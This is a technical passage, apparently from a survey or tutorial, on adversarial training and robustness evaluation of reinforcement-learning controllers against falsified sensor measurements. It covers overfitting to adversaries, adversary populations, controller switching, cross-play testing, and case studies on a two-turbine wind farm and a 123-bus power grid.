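A controller that hasn't learned its task yet gains little from a strong adversary. One option is to train it on true measurements first, as Schott and colleagues did. Another is to give the adversary a tiny budget at first and then raise it. VALT increased κ from zero and used the full worst-case weight only for the last 10% to 20% of training. A gradual start won't make an unsuitable algorithm work, though. When WocaR, an earlier defence, was adapted to SAC for the VALT experiments, training deteriorated on all four robots as the errors grew.

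The share of clean experience matters as well. If a fraction p of episodes has true measurements, training maximizes roughly

p × (clean performance) + (1 − p) × (performance under attack)

so p sets how much robustness the engineer will trade for ordinary performance. ATLA in its published form has p = 0. The VALT experiments found that an even mix generally worked well. HalfCheetah could train under constant attack, but on the Ant the version with an adversary network became too pessimistic and training broke down. With no attacked experience at all, alternating SAC controllers became too optimistic.

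Steadily raising the share of perturbed experience until training ends can hurt performance. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compared a fixed probability of perturbation, one that rose linearly, and an adaptive one that depended on the controller's performance. After a million steps, the rising schedule scored 30.7 on Hopper under adversarial conditions, compared with 83.5 for the fixed one. It also lowered performance under normal conditions, because the last updates came mostly from perturbed experience. The adaptive schedule limited this loss. It therefore seems reasonable to start with half clean episodes and adjust the share when clean performance starts to fall.

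Less evidence is available on how many updates each side should get. Each side usually gets one, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare this with other ratios. One way to check the balance is to freeze the controller occasionally and train a new adversary against it, as *UACER* does at the end of training. If the new adversary does much more harm than the current adversary, the current adversary is lagging and needs more updates. If the controller's reward under attack stays near its minimum, the adversary should get fewer updates or a smaller budget. The second version of VALT resets its adversary network every 1,000 or 2,000 steps and retrains it. This made training slightly more stable, perhaps because an adversary that never restarts can get stuck on one kind of attack.

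## Detecting and preventing overfitting to the adversary

A controller overfits to its adversary when it learns to counter that adversary's attacks but can still fail under other measurement errors within the same limits. This can happen when the adversary keeps using one kind of attack, because the controller only has to learn to counter that kind. Its reward under attack then rises just as it would if it were becoming more robust, so the rewards recorded during training can't reveal the overfitting.

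### A controller that has learned one error

In the water tank, a controller trained against an adversary that always adds b learns to subtract b from every reading. As the previous section explained, a sensor error e then leaves the level b − e above the mark. That distance is 0 under the training adversary, b when the sensor is accurate and 2b when the error is −b. An ordinary controller is never more than b from the mark, so this training has doubled the largest possible distance.

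The table compares both with an overcautious controller, which ignores readings within ±b.

| Controller | Error +b | Accurate sensor | Error −b | Accurate sensor, after an inflow raises the level to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −b | 0 | b | 0 |
| Subtracts b | 0 | b | 2b | b |
| Ignores readings within ±b | 0 | 0 | 0 | b |

*Level at which the tank settles, measured from the mark. In the first three columns the level starts at the mark.*

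The overcautious controller treats positive and negative errors alike, so it hasn't overfitted to either. It fails when the sensor is accurate and a real disturbance needs correcting.

Whether a controller has forgotten something depends on what it could do earlier. An ordinary controller that is trained this way forgets how to use an accurate sensor, as some of Quick and colleagues' wind-farm controllers did. A controller trained against +b from the start would behave identically without having forgotten anything. An engineer therefore has to detect forgetting by comparing a controller with its earlier versions, and overfitting by comparing how it performs against different adversaries.

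*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes the same fault in a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies a side wind. If the wind at a certain point always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it there and may become unstable when the wind stops. An adversary that draws each gust separately from a bell curve is little better, because gusts from a narrow curve are almost as predictable as a fixed wind, and those from a wide curve cancel out over time. Neither curve prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

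For the tank, the missing adversary chooses an error of +b or −b with equal probability at the start of each episode and keeps it there throughout. The best fixed correction against this adversary is zero.

### Overfitting on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper controller in 2021 on critic-guided attacks that falsified its measurements, and it clearly overfit to them. It scored 2,681 under that same attack, almost as much as with true measurements, but only 291 under the learned adversary, which was worse than a controller with no defence.

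Critic-guided attacks follow a fixed recipe, which may be why a controller can learn to counter them. Vinitsky and colleagues found that controllers can also overfit to adversaries that learn. Their adversaries altered the controller's actions rather than its measurements. Each adversary saw the true state, as the controller did, and added its own command to the controller's, with at most a quarter of the controller's strength.

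In one experiment, several controllers each trained against a single adversary, with a different random seed for each run. Every controller did well against its own adversary but very badly against those from the other runs. All the adversaries obeyed the same limits, so an engineer who looked only at the final training reward would have badly overestimated the controllers' robustness.

### Training against several adversaries

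The proposed remedy, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), trains one controller against several adversaries:

1. Start the controller and n adversaries as random networks.
2. For each episode, pick one adversary at random, with equal probabilities.
3. After a batch of episodes, update the controller with PPO on all of them, and update each adversary only on the episodes in which it played.
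4. Repeat from step 2.

Unlike the stored opponents in the previous section, these adversaries keep learning. Their reward doesn't encourage them to differ, so variety comes only from their different starting weights and the randomness of training. But if the controller learns to correct for the way one adversary shifts the measurements, another can gain reward by shifting them in the opposite direction.

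Controllers trained with three adversaries still performed well when Vinitsky and colleagues tested them against adversaries from other training runs. This could be because the adversaries were weaker, since each had received only a third of the training. The researchers therefore also tested the controllers on altered robots with no adversary. They chose the training settings using tasks with changed mass and friction, then evaluated the controllers on eight held-out tasks in which separate body parts had unusually high or low friction.

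| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

*Mean reward on the held-out tasks, over ten training runs. From Vinitsky and colleagues (2020).*

Training against a population of adversaries instead of one made a large difference only on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, five adversaries gave 13% more reward than one, and on Ant the number hardly mattered. A single adversary didn't reliably help. On the Hopper tasks used for choosing settings, training against one adversary gave a reward of 1,094, slightly less than the 1,182 from training with none, while three adversaries gave 2,039.

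Training on random mass and friction did best on two of the three robots, but it had an advantage because it varied the same physical properties as the tests. On HalfCheetah it did much worse than ordinary training, apparently because the controller got better at low friction and worse in all other conditions. Random training maximizes the average over all conditions, so it can favor a controller that does badly in some of them.

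Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two reasons why populations help. Several adversaries can approximate a random mixture of attacks (like the coin toss in the tank), which a single adversary of the usual kind can't represent. Alternatively, having more adversaries may make it more likely that at least one is strong. They had no theory or experiment to show which explanation is right. If the first is right, giving a single adversary a random number at the start of each episode might be enough, and this would be much simpler than training a population.

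On Hopper, the test reward rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined up to eleven, the most that fitted in the computers' memory. The group kept the total number of training steps constant, so with eleven adversaries, each got about an eleventh of the experience. They suspect that these adversaries were undertrained and that the controller learned to exploit their mistakes, but they didn't test this by giving each adversary more data. The best number also depends on the task, since five adversaries did better than three on HalfCheetah.

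It is uncertain how far this carries over to false measurements. A controller that sees the true state can observe the effect of a push and respond to it. The tank's controller can't distinguish an error of +b from one of −b, so training against both can reduce the worst deviation from 2b to b but no further.

### Switching between controllers in operation

A single controller has to compromise between all the adversaries it might face. If it is prepared for the worst attack, it usually earns less reward when the attack is weak or absent. The PROTECTED method in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this compromise by preparing several controllers and learning during operation which one to use.

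The method trains a set of controllers, adding one at a time. It searches for each new controller together with an adversary, so that under this adversary the new controller beats the best one already in the set by as much as possible. The search therefore favors attacks that the existing controllers handle badly and a new one could handle well, rather than attacks that do the most harm.

In the tank example, suppose the set starts with the ordinary controller, whose correction is 0. The largest possible gains are at errors of ±b, so the search adds a controller with a correction of b and then one with a correction of −b. The largest remaining gains are then at errors of ±b/2. The search stops when no new controller would gain more than a chosen threshold δ.

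The method picks a controller at random at the start of each episode and records the total reward. It divides this reward by the probability with which it picked that controller, to compensate for picking some controllers less often. It adds the result to the controller's running total S, then sets each controller's new probability in proportion to exp(ηS), so controllers with higher rewards are soon picked more often. The parameter η controls how fast the probabilities change.

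Suppose the set has K controllers, each episode has H steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. After T episodes, the expected average shortfall per episode, compared with the best fixed choice of controller, is at most

2H × √(K ln K / T) + δ

For five controllers and 800 episodes, the first term is 0.2H, or a fifth of the highest possible reward. Reducing it to 0.02H would take about 80,000 episodes. In the experiments, the method learned faster than this, finding the best controller for a fixed attack within 800 episodes. Even that could be slow on a real plant, where 800 episodes would take more than two years if each lasted a day.

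The table compares PROTECTED with alternating training and with WocaR, an earlier defence. Each cell gives the score with true measurements, then the lowest score under four types of attack.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training, memory and smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| WocaR | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
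| PROTECTED, five controllers | 3,652 / 2,526 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

*Average reward over 50 episodes, from Liu and colleagues (2024).*

PROTECTED did best in every cell, though its lead under attack on Hopper and HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes. It also earned a higher average reward than the single controllers when the attacker switched between no attack and a strong one. Three controllers were enough to beat the other methods, but took about twice as long to train. Some tasks would need far more controllers. Liu and colleagues construct one with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ controllers leaves a substantial gap.

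A more serious limitation is that the method needs access to the reward. A simulator can compute the reward from the true state, but in the tank the reward depends on the true level, and the only instrument that measures the level is the one under attack. The operator would need an independent measure of success that the attacker can't falsify, such as the power a wind farm delivers to the grid. Where such a measure exists, PROTECTED looks useful against sensor biases that last for many episodes, but it can't do much about a fault that starts and does its damage within a single episode.

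### Testing against new adversaries

Neither a population nor a set of controllers guarantees that the result is robust, so the engineer still has to test it. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Freeze the controller, including the constants that rescale its measurements.
2. Train new adversaries from scratch against it, within the same limits as in training, using several methods, settings and random seeds.
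3. Fill in a cross-play matrix. Its rows are the controllers from every training run, along with earlier saved versions. Its columns are all the adversaries, old and new, plus true measurements and ordinary sensor faults.
4. Keep some adversaries out of the matrix until every choice about settings and controllers is final, and then use them for the reported result.
5. Repeat the whole training with different seeds and report the median run.

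The second step takes the most compute and is the hardest to replace. Swapping adversaries between runs takes little compute because they already exist, but each of them learned to attack a different controller. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained PA-AD adversaries with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defended controllers. They listed the most harmful 5% of combinations for each controller and found little overlap between the lists. An engineer who tunes an attack on one controller and reuses its settings on another is therefore likely to overestimate the second controller's robustness.

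Strong adversaries can also be very rare. In the Walker2d search described earlier, only one of 216 combinations of settings worked well, so a random sample of 30 would have had a 14% chance of including it.

Andam and colleagues used 2,328 adversaries per controller: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 plain learned adversaries and 432 from Robust Sarsa. Testing six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a search grid for the same three attacks and trains each PA-AD or plain learned adversary for 2 million steps, as many as were used to train many of the controllers in earlier sections. Engineers without that much computing time may come close with a random search. Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 random settings for Robust Sarsa against one defence. These never beat the full grid, but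 the gap shrank as they tried more settings.

The reliability of a published worst-case score depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for attacks, and a more thorough search can reveal a much lower score. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, WocaR's lowest score on HalfCheetah was 4,269. Andam and colleagues retrained WocaR and tested it against more adversaries, and its lowest score was −89. The whole drop can't be attributed to the extra adversaries, because the retrained version also left out a smoothness penalty that earlier versions had included, and the simulator was newer.

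With so many adversaries, a controller's ranking can also depend on how its scores are summarized. Andam and colleagues compared five controllers under 432 attacks each. The controller with the best mean and median scores failed completely under some attacks. Another never failed so badly, but ranked lower because it did worse against ordinary attacks. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score, or the average over the most harmful few percent of attacks, which depends less on a single result. An operator who expects only weak attacks might reasonably average over a larger share of the attacks tested.

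Ordinary faults belong in the matrix because a controller that is robust to one kind of disturbance may not be robust to another. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) froze controllers from many training methods and tested them on the same disturbances, including noisy, biased and missing measurements. Methods did not reliably do best on the disturbance they were designed for. Alternating training with memory and a smoothness penalty scored best on both false measurements and disturbed actions, though it had trained only on false measurements. But in a further test on Hopper, delays reduced that controller's score by about two-thirds. Late readings are a common sensor fault, and they may fall outside a limit on the size of the error.

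Holding out adversaries matters because choosing the best of many controllers favors those that scored well by luck. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the training reward can't guide this choice, since a high reward may only mean that the adversary was weak. They used separate tasks for choosing settings and for reporting results. Andam and colleagues chose each method's final settings by testing against the full collection of attacks and apparently reported scores from the same collection, so those scores may be somewhat too high.

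### The 2021 protocol

The protocol that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021 is a good example of how much work a fair comparison takes:

1. Train 21 controllers with each method, with the same settings but different seeds.
2. Attack all 21 with random noise, critic-guided attacks, action-difference attacks and Robust Sarsa. Rank the controllers by their lowest score.
3. Keep the one in the middle of the ranking.
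4. Train 100 to 200 new adversaries against it by reinforcement learning, with different learning rates and other settings.
5. Report the lowest average reward under any attack.

Taking the median protects against reporting a lucky run. Results vary so much between training runs that the best of 21 controllers would be a poor guide to what another engineer would get by training one. The median is less relevant to someone who will train 21 controllers and install the best. They should choose the best controller using one group of adversaries and measure its performance against another.

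The protocol has some weaknesses. It tested learned adversaries only on the controller that ranked in the middle under the other attacks, and that controller might have ranked differently under learned adversaries. Each published score also describes one controller, so the stated spread shows the variation between episodes, not between training runs.

Taking the lowest of many averages adds its own bias, which makes controllers look less robust than they are. Suppose 200 adversaries are equally harmful and the reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 700, about the same as for the best-defended Walker2d controller under the learned adversary. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of about 99 points, and the lowest of the 200 averages will typically be about 270 points too low. Running the most harmful adversary again on new episodes and reporting that result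 removes this bias and takes little compute. Andam and colleagues instead ran every attack for 1,000 episodes, which makes the bias much smaller.

In practice, missed attacks have been a bigger problem than this bias, as PA-AD's later success against the best-defended Ant controller showed.

### Telling the faults apart

Each fault leaves a different pattern in the cross-play matrix.

| Fault | Pattern |
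|---|---|
| Overfitting to one adversary | High reward against the training adversary, much lower against adversaries from other runs and new ones |
| Forgetting | An earlier version of the same controller does better on true measurements or against an earlier adversary |
| Excess caution | Similar reward in most columns, but well below an ordinary controller's on true measurements |
| Training adversaries too weak | Good reward against every training adversary, including those from other runs, but low against new ones |

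Suppose one run on the tank produces an adversary that always adds b to the measurement, and another run produces one that always subtracts b. Each controller settles at the mark against its own adversary and 2b away against the other's. A controller trained against both settles b away against either. If the engineer tests each controller only against the adversaries it trained with, this third controller looks the worst, although it is the only one that settles within b of the mark under every permitted error.

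The faults can occur together, and fixing one may leave the other. The controller that subtracts b does badly when the sensor is accurate, so an engineer might make half of the training episodes clean. The controller then subtracts b/2, as in the first round of the previous section's stored collection, and an error of −b still moves the level by 1.5b. Only training that includes errors of −b reduces this to b.

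## A worked case: two wind turbines with falsified sensors

In April 2026, Quick and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark compared training a controller against an adversary with training it on random noise, in a simulated two-turbine wind farm. The adversarially trained controller did far better under attack. However, the result comes from very few training runs, and a much simpler controller might have done as well.

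### Wakes and yaw steering

A wind turbine leaves a wake of slow, turbulent air behind it, and a second turbine standing in that wake produces less power. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind deflects its wake to one side, so that more of it misses the turbine behind. *WindGym* (Nilsen, Quick and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the open-source simulator that the study used, describes this remedy. The angle between the wind and the direction a turbine faces is its yaw offset. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026), most wind farms don't steer their wakes but point each turbine straight into the wind, which maximizes that turbine's output but not necessarily the whole farm's.

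Steering costs the front turbine some power. Simley, Fleming and King (2020), in *Design and analysis of a wake steering controller with wind direction variability*, model a turbine's power as proportional to

u³ × cos^1.88(γ)

where u is the wind speed and γ is the yaw offset. At an offset of 20°, a turbine keeps 89% of its power. Suppose the wake slows the wind at the back turbine by 25%. The back turbine then makes 0.75³ = 0.42 times as much power as the front one, and the pair makes 1.42. If a 20° offset reduces the slowdown to 12%, the pair makes 0.89 + 0.68 = 1.57, a gain of 10%. If the front turbine turns by 20° and the wake still slows the back one by 25%, the pair makes only 1.31, a loss of 8%.

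Which way the front turbine should turn depends on the wind direction. When two turbines stand in an east–west line and the wind blows from due west (270°), the wake hits the back turbine directly. If the wind comes from slightly north of west, the wake already passes a little to the south, and the controller should push it further south. If the wind comes from slightly south of west, the controller should push the wake north. The field experiment in *Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model* (2022) confirmed that steering can raise or lower a farm's power depending on the wind and the offsets. In another field test, which Simley and colleagues cite, steering raised the energy from a pair of turbines by 4% on average over the wind directions where it was active.

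### The simulated farm

Quick and colleagues simulated two Vestas V80 turbines, which have 80-metre rotors, in an east–west line, 560 metres (seven rotor diameters) apart. *Dependence of optimal wind turbine spacing on wind farm length* (2017) gives the same rotor size and spacing for Horns Rev, a real wind farm of 80 turbines.

At the start of each episode, the program draws a wind speed between 6 and 7 metres per second and a direction between 267° and 273°. The simulation has no turbulence. At either end of the direction range, the centre of an undeflected wake misses the back turbine's hub by 560 × tan 3°, or about 29 metres. This is less than the rotor's 40-metre radius, so an undeflected wake always covers at least part of the back rotor, and steering the wake can nearly always help.

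Every 10 seconds, the controller chooses a change in each turbine's yaw offset. It receives the current and ten previous readings of four signals from each turbine (wind speed, wind direction, yaw offset and power), for a total of 88 numbers covering 100 seconds. At these speeds the wind takes 80 to 93 seconds to cross the 560 metres between the turbines, so the history is barely long enough to link a turn of the front turbine to its effect on the back one.

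The reward compares the farm's power with that of a baseline that always faces the wind:

r = (power under this controller) / (power with no steering) − 1

Both are true powers, averaged over the last ten control steps. A reward of 0.08 therefore means 8% more power than without steering.

Both the controller and the adversary learned using PPO, with a discount factor of 0.99 and networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each. A training round of 250,000 steps equals 29 days of operation.

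### What the adversary could falsify

The table gives the limits on the adversary, which saw the true state, and on the procedural noise that Quick and colleagues used for comparison.

| Signal | Largest bias, adversary or noise | Largest change per step, adversary | Added random noise, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | ±4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Wind direction | ±10° | 1° | 2° |
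| Yaw offset | ±20° | 2° | 0 |
| Power | ±0.5 MW | 0.05 MW | 0 |

*Limits from Quick and colleagues (2026). The last column applies only to the procedural noise.*

The adversary starts every episode with an error of zero and needs ten steps, or 100 seconds, to reach its limit. The procedural bias is present from the first reading. An error in wind direction also carries over into the measured yaw offset, because the turbine measures its yaw relative to the wind:

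measured yaw = true yaw + yaw error − direction error

The yaw reading can therefore be wrong by up to 30°.

These limits are very wide for this farm. The true wind direction varies over 6°, and the adversary can shift the reading by 10° either way. The true wind speed varies by 1 metre per second, and the adversary can shift the reading by 4. The limit on power errors is about as large as a turbine's true output, since a wind of 7 metres per second carries roughly 1.06 MW through an 80-metre rotor and a turbine captures at most about half of that. Once the adversary has had time to build up its errors, the controller cannot determine from any single reading where in its range the wind lies.

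### How the three schedules compared

Quick and colleagues trained controllers with the arms race, the stored collection (which they call Synthetic Self Play) and self-play. They then tested each schedule's controllers with that schedule's adversaries, with true measurements and with procedural noise, in 2,000-second episodes under five fixed wind conditions.

Controllers trained against the stored collection did best with true measurements and with procedural noise in nearly every round. But after round 8, they lost the ability to operate with true measurements. Self-play controllers got worse with true measurements after the first round, then slowly recovered.

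Forgetting was more common in the arms race. Controller 6 could no longer cope with procedural noise, and controller 9 could no longer cope with true measurements. Elsewhere in the paper, Quick and colleagues report that the arms race's score with true measurements was lowest at round 4 and recovered after round 6, so it is unclear when the worst forgetting happened. Few of the arms-race controllers beat the baseline against a broad range of adversaries.

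For the final comparison, the group took the best controller and the most harmful adversary from each schedule, and added a controller trained on procedural noise. The arms-race controller produced 7.9% more power than the baseline even against the adversary that harmed it most. The noise-trained controller lost 39% in its worst case. The group gives only one other worst-case figure for a rival, a loss of 32%.

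Which schedule produced the most harmful adversary depends on the comparison. Self-play's adversaries did the most harm to a conventional controller, and by far the most to the controllers from their own schedule. The arms-race adversary did the most harm in the final comparison. These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because each comparison uses different controllers, and self-play's adversaries faced controllers that they already dominated. But no single adversary from the study can represent the worst case.

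### The attack on the power reading

The paper plots one self-play adversary's attack on two controllers. Against the noise-trained controller, the adversary drove the back turbine's power reading to zero and falsified other signals at the same time. The controller responded with yaw offsets so extreme that Quick and colleagues think they would probably break a real turbine. According to Simley and colleagues' formula, losing 39% of the farm's power would take an offset of about 40° on both turbines if the wake stayed the same. Against the same adversary, arms-race controller 7 produced 15.76% more power than the baseline.

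Power readings near zero probably occurred during the noise-trained controller's training, because the procedural bias could also reach 0.5 MW. They are much less likely to have occurred together with the other errors. Suppose each of the eight signals has its own random bias, and a harmful combination needs every bias to exceed 80% of its limit in one particular direction. The chance of this is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million, and a round of 250,000 steps contains only 1,250 episodes of the length used in the tests. A trained adversary can search for such a combination, which is probably its main advantage in this case.

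### The expert controller

The conventional controller in these tests, which Quick and colleagues call the expert, uses the wake model PyWake to calculate the best yaw offsets for the measured wind speed and direction. False readings affect only this calculation, because the turbines apply the offsets relative to the true mean wind direction, which the simulator supplies.

Suppose the wind blows from the east and the sensor is wrong by 90°, so PyWake assumes a north wind. In a north wind, neither turbine stands in the other's wake, so PyWake may well set both offsets to zero. The turbines then face the true wind, exactly as in the baseline. Quick and colleagues conclude that false readings can at most reduce the expert's power to the baseline level. In their tests, the expert did very well with true measurements, and its power fell to about the baseline under four of the arms-race adversaries.

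The guarantee looks too strong for smaller errors. If the wind comes from 272° and the sensor shows 268°, PyWake will turn the front turbine the wrong way and push the wake back towards the turbine behind. The front turbine loses power and the back one gains little or nothing. Quick, King and colleagues (2020), in *Wake steering optimization under uncertainty*, studied a similar pair of turbines, five diameters apart. When the wind direction was very uncertain, offsets calculated as if it were known exactly produced about 10% less power than no steering. Training an adversary specifically against the expert would show how far below the baseline the expert can fall.

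The expert also has the true wind direction when it turns the turbines, while the learned controllers do not. Quick and colleagues justify this by noting that real turbines usually have safety limits against extreme misalignment. A fair comparison would give the learned controllers the same limits. Simley and colleagues, for example, cap offsets at 20° to reduce strain on the turbines. Under that cap, each turbine would keep at least 89% of the power available to it. The noise-trained controller could then lose about 11%, plus any loss from steering the wake onto the back turbine. Much of the gap between −39% and +7.9% might therefore come from the missing cap rather than the difference in training.

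### How far the result can be trusted

Quick and colleagues write that other training seeds would almost certainly give different results, but their adversarial study has no repeated runs to measure that variation, and it used only five test conditions. Another study from the same university shows that much more testing is practical. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026) trained each version of a four-turbine controller with five seeds and tested every saved controller in 168 cases. They still warned that five seeds might be too few to explain why one version gained 4.64% and others 3.78%.

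The noise-trained controller may also have had less training than the arms-race controllers. Quick and colleagues do not state how long it trained. If each arms-race controller continued from the one before, as the bouts of forgetting imply, controller 7 had trained for nearly 2 million steps. If the noise-trained controller had only one round, some of its weakness may come from too little training. In the sister study, the average gain rose from about 4% after 250,000 steps to just over 6% after 500,000. That study used SAC and larger turbines, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but they suggest that one round is short.

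The way the controller was selected also favors the arms race. From about ten controllers, the group picked the one with the highest average score against the arms race's adversaries, then scored it against a set that included one of those adversaries. There was apparently only one noise-trained controller. If ten equally good controllers have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best will typically score 15 points above their average. For selection alone to explain a gap of 47 points, the standard deviation would have to be about three times as large, which seems unlikely, but one run can't rule it out.

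The +7.9% is also the worst result against only a few selected adversaries. Quick and colleagues found that arms-race adversaries consistently dominated the controllers they had trained against, so Controller 7 may do worse against its own opponent, unless that opponent was among those selected. Attacking the frozen controller with new adversaries, as the previous section recommends, would give a better estimate.

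Even if the gap is real, it may not be due to the adversary's targeting of its errors. The procedural bias stays constant while the adversary's errors change over time, so the arms-race controller may have benefited simply from practice with changing errors. To test this, an engineer could train another controller on errors that wander at random within the adversary's size and rate limits, with the same number of steps, seeds and chances of selection as the arms-race controller.

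The steady wind makes steering look more valuable than it would be on a real farm. Simley and colleagues simulated two turbines, five rotor diameters apart, in wind that kept changing direction. Offsets designed for a steady wind recovered 1.42% of the power lost to wakes, while offsets designed for a changing wind recovered 3.24%.

### Would a nearly fixed offset do as well?

The adversary's limits are wider than the range of wind conditions, so the arms-race controller may have learned to hold a nearly fixed offset and make little use of its sensors. Quick and colleagues didn't test this, but several details make it plausible.

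The best offset hardly depends on the wind within such a narrow range. For an east–west pair five diameters apart, Simley and colleagues found that the best offset jumps to their 20° cap as the wind passes 270°, and that it changes little with wind speed. The scaling of the measurements also makes the wind direction hard to use. The controller's inputs are scaled so that 360° spans the interval from −1 to 1, which leaves the 6° range a width of only about 0.03.

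The 15.76% gain under attack is also suspiciously high. Quick, King and colleagues found in 2020 that a pair of turbines could gain at most about 15% from steering when the controller knew the wind exactly. Their turbines and spacing were different, so the comparison is rough. But if a controller gains about as much under attack as another could with perfect information, it may not be using its sensors much.

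A single constant offset probably isn't enough, though, because the correct direction to turn changes at 270°. With the illustrative numbers from the start of this section, a constant offset would gain 10% on one side of 270° and lose up to 8% on the other. If the test conditions fell equally on both sides, the average gain could be as low as 1%. The arms-race controller could have reached 7.9% with a constant offset only if most of the five conditions were on the same side.

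But the set-up gives the controller an easy way to find the correct side. The adversary's error starts at zero, so the first reading of the wind direction is correct, and the second can be wrong by at most 1°. In the sister study, turbines could turn by 5° per control step. At a similar speed, a controller could turn the front turbine 20° to the correct side within four steps and then stop responding to the sensor. The adversary would have almost no effect on this strategy, but the strategy would be much less reliable with a real sensor that was already biased when the controller started.

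A control run with two hand-written rules would settle the question:

1. Hold the front turbine at a constant offset and keep the back turbine facing the wind. Try every offset from −30° to +30° and keep the best.
2. Read the wind direction once, at the start. Turn the front turbine to the side that this reading calls for, then hold it there for the rest of the episode.

Both rules should apply their offsets relative to the true wind direction, as the expert does. A second version should track the offset by adding up its own commands, because the learned controllers don't have access to the true direction. The test should use the original five wind conditions and then a finer grid from 267° to 273°.

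The run needs no training, and the simulator and the study's training scripts are public. The adversary can't affect either rule, because the first uses no readings and the second uses only the one reading that is always correct. One simulation per wind condition therefore gives each rule's score against every adversary in the study. If either rule gains about 8%, the arms-race controller's robustness requires no skill at handling false measurements. If both fall well short, the controller must be getting useful information from its later readings, even though the adversary can falsify all of them.

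## Results in power grids, drones and robots

The wind-farm adversary learned its attacks by reinforcement learning, whereas studies of other systems have mostly used gradient attacks. Training against gradient attacks helped in a simulated power grid and, less clearly, on a simulated drone. On robots that steer by camera or laser scanner, this training did more harm than good in ordinary use.

### Voltage control on a 123-bus network

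Voltage drops along a power line as customers draw current, and solar panels can raise it again. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) trained a controller to keep voltage steady on a standard test network with 123 buses (connection points) and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the controller adjusts transformer taps, capacitor banks, batteries and the solar panels' inverters. Its inputs are the voltage at every bus, the charge of each battery and its own previous settings. It loses reward for voltages outside the permitted band, for power lost in the network and for frequent switching, which wears out the devices.

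The controller is a double deep Q-network, which estimates the return from each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. It trained for 9,000 simulated days. The adversary could falsify only the voltages, each by up to 0.1, and used FGSM or 20 steps of PGD to steer the controller towards the action with the lowest estimated return.

That limit is large for this plant. The simulator, described in *PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021), expresses each voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. Anything outside 0.95 to 1.05 is a violation, so an error of 0.1 is twice the permitted deviation. It can make a bus at 0.92, which needs more voltage, read 1.02. It also equals 16 tap positions of 0.00625 each, the furthest a tap changer can move from neutral. Chung and Zhang chose 0.1 to challenge the controller without creating unrealistic states. An error this large seems more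 realistic for tampering than for ordinary faults, which would rarely shift many meters by 10% at once.

| Training | True measurements | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True measurements only | −7.11 (650) | −23.34 (3,000) | −19.96 (5,437) |
| With FGSM attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 (0) | −10.35 (257) |
| With PGD attacks | −6.73 | −9.16 (0) | −8.49 (0) |

*Average reward per simulated day, with the total number of voltage violations over 50 days in brackets where available. From Chung and Zhang.*

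PGD caused 4.5 violations an hour on the undefended controller, and none after PGD training. FGSM reduced the undefended controller's reward more than PGD did, although PGD caused more violations. This can happen because the reward depends on the size of each violation and on switching, neither of which is included in the violation count. FGSM also reduced the PGD-trained controller's reward more than PGD did. That controller kept every voltage within limits under FGSM, but it made 8.69 switches an hour, compared with 6.24 under PGD. Training on PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, therefore did not make FGSM harmless, and the remaining damage was probably mostly wear on the devices.

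The test attacks had the same size limit and settings as the training attacks. Testing each controller on the other's attack is a useful check, but both attacks follow the controller's gradients. Chung and Zhang did not try a learned adversary or a constant bias. A learned adversary's ability to plan ahead may matter less here than on a walking robot, because each hour's voltages depend mainly on that hour's demand and device settings. Only the batteries' charge and the cost of switching link one hour to the next. But adversarial training can also make a network's gradients a poor guide for attacks, so an attack that doesn't use gradients would still be a valuable test.

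Attacks began at episode 1,000 and then occurred with probability 0.5. Chung and Zhang delayed them because strong early attacks had caused instability and overfitting, and they wanted the controller to form a stable policy first. The policy may not have been very stable by then. The controller started by choosing every action at random, and the share of random actions was multiplied repeatedly by 0.9995. If that happened once per episode, which would bring the share to about 1% by the end of training, 61% of actions were still random when the attacks began.

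### Why the grid controller also improved without attacks

PGD training improved the reward with true measurements by about 5%, from −7.11 to −6.73. The undefended controller is a weak baseline, however, because it broke the voltage limits 650 times even when every reading was correct. It also learned more slowly than the other two. Chung and Zhang suggest that training only on true measurements gave it too little experience of difficult conditions.

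The learning rule makes this plausible. After each action, it estimates the value of the next state from the false reading, as if the grid were in that condition. An earlier section described how Zhang and colleagues corrected the same shortcut in the critic-guided attack. In training, the shortcut may give the controller practice on a wider range of grid conditions. If so, random changes to the voltages might have helped as much, but the study did not include a controller trained on them. It also appears to have only one controller of each type, so a 5% difference could be due to chance.

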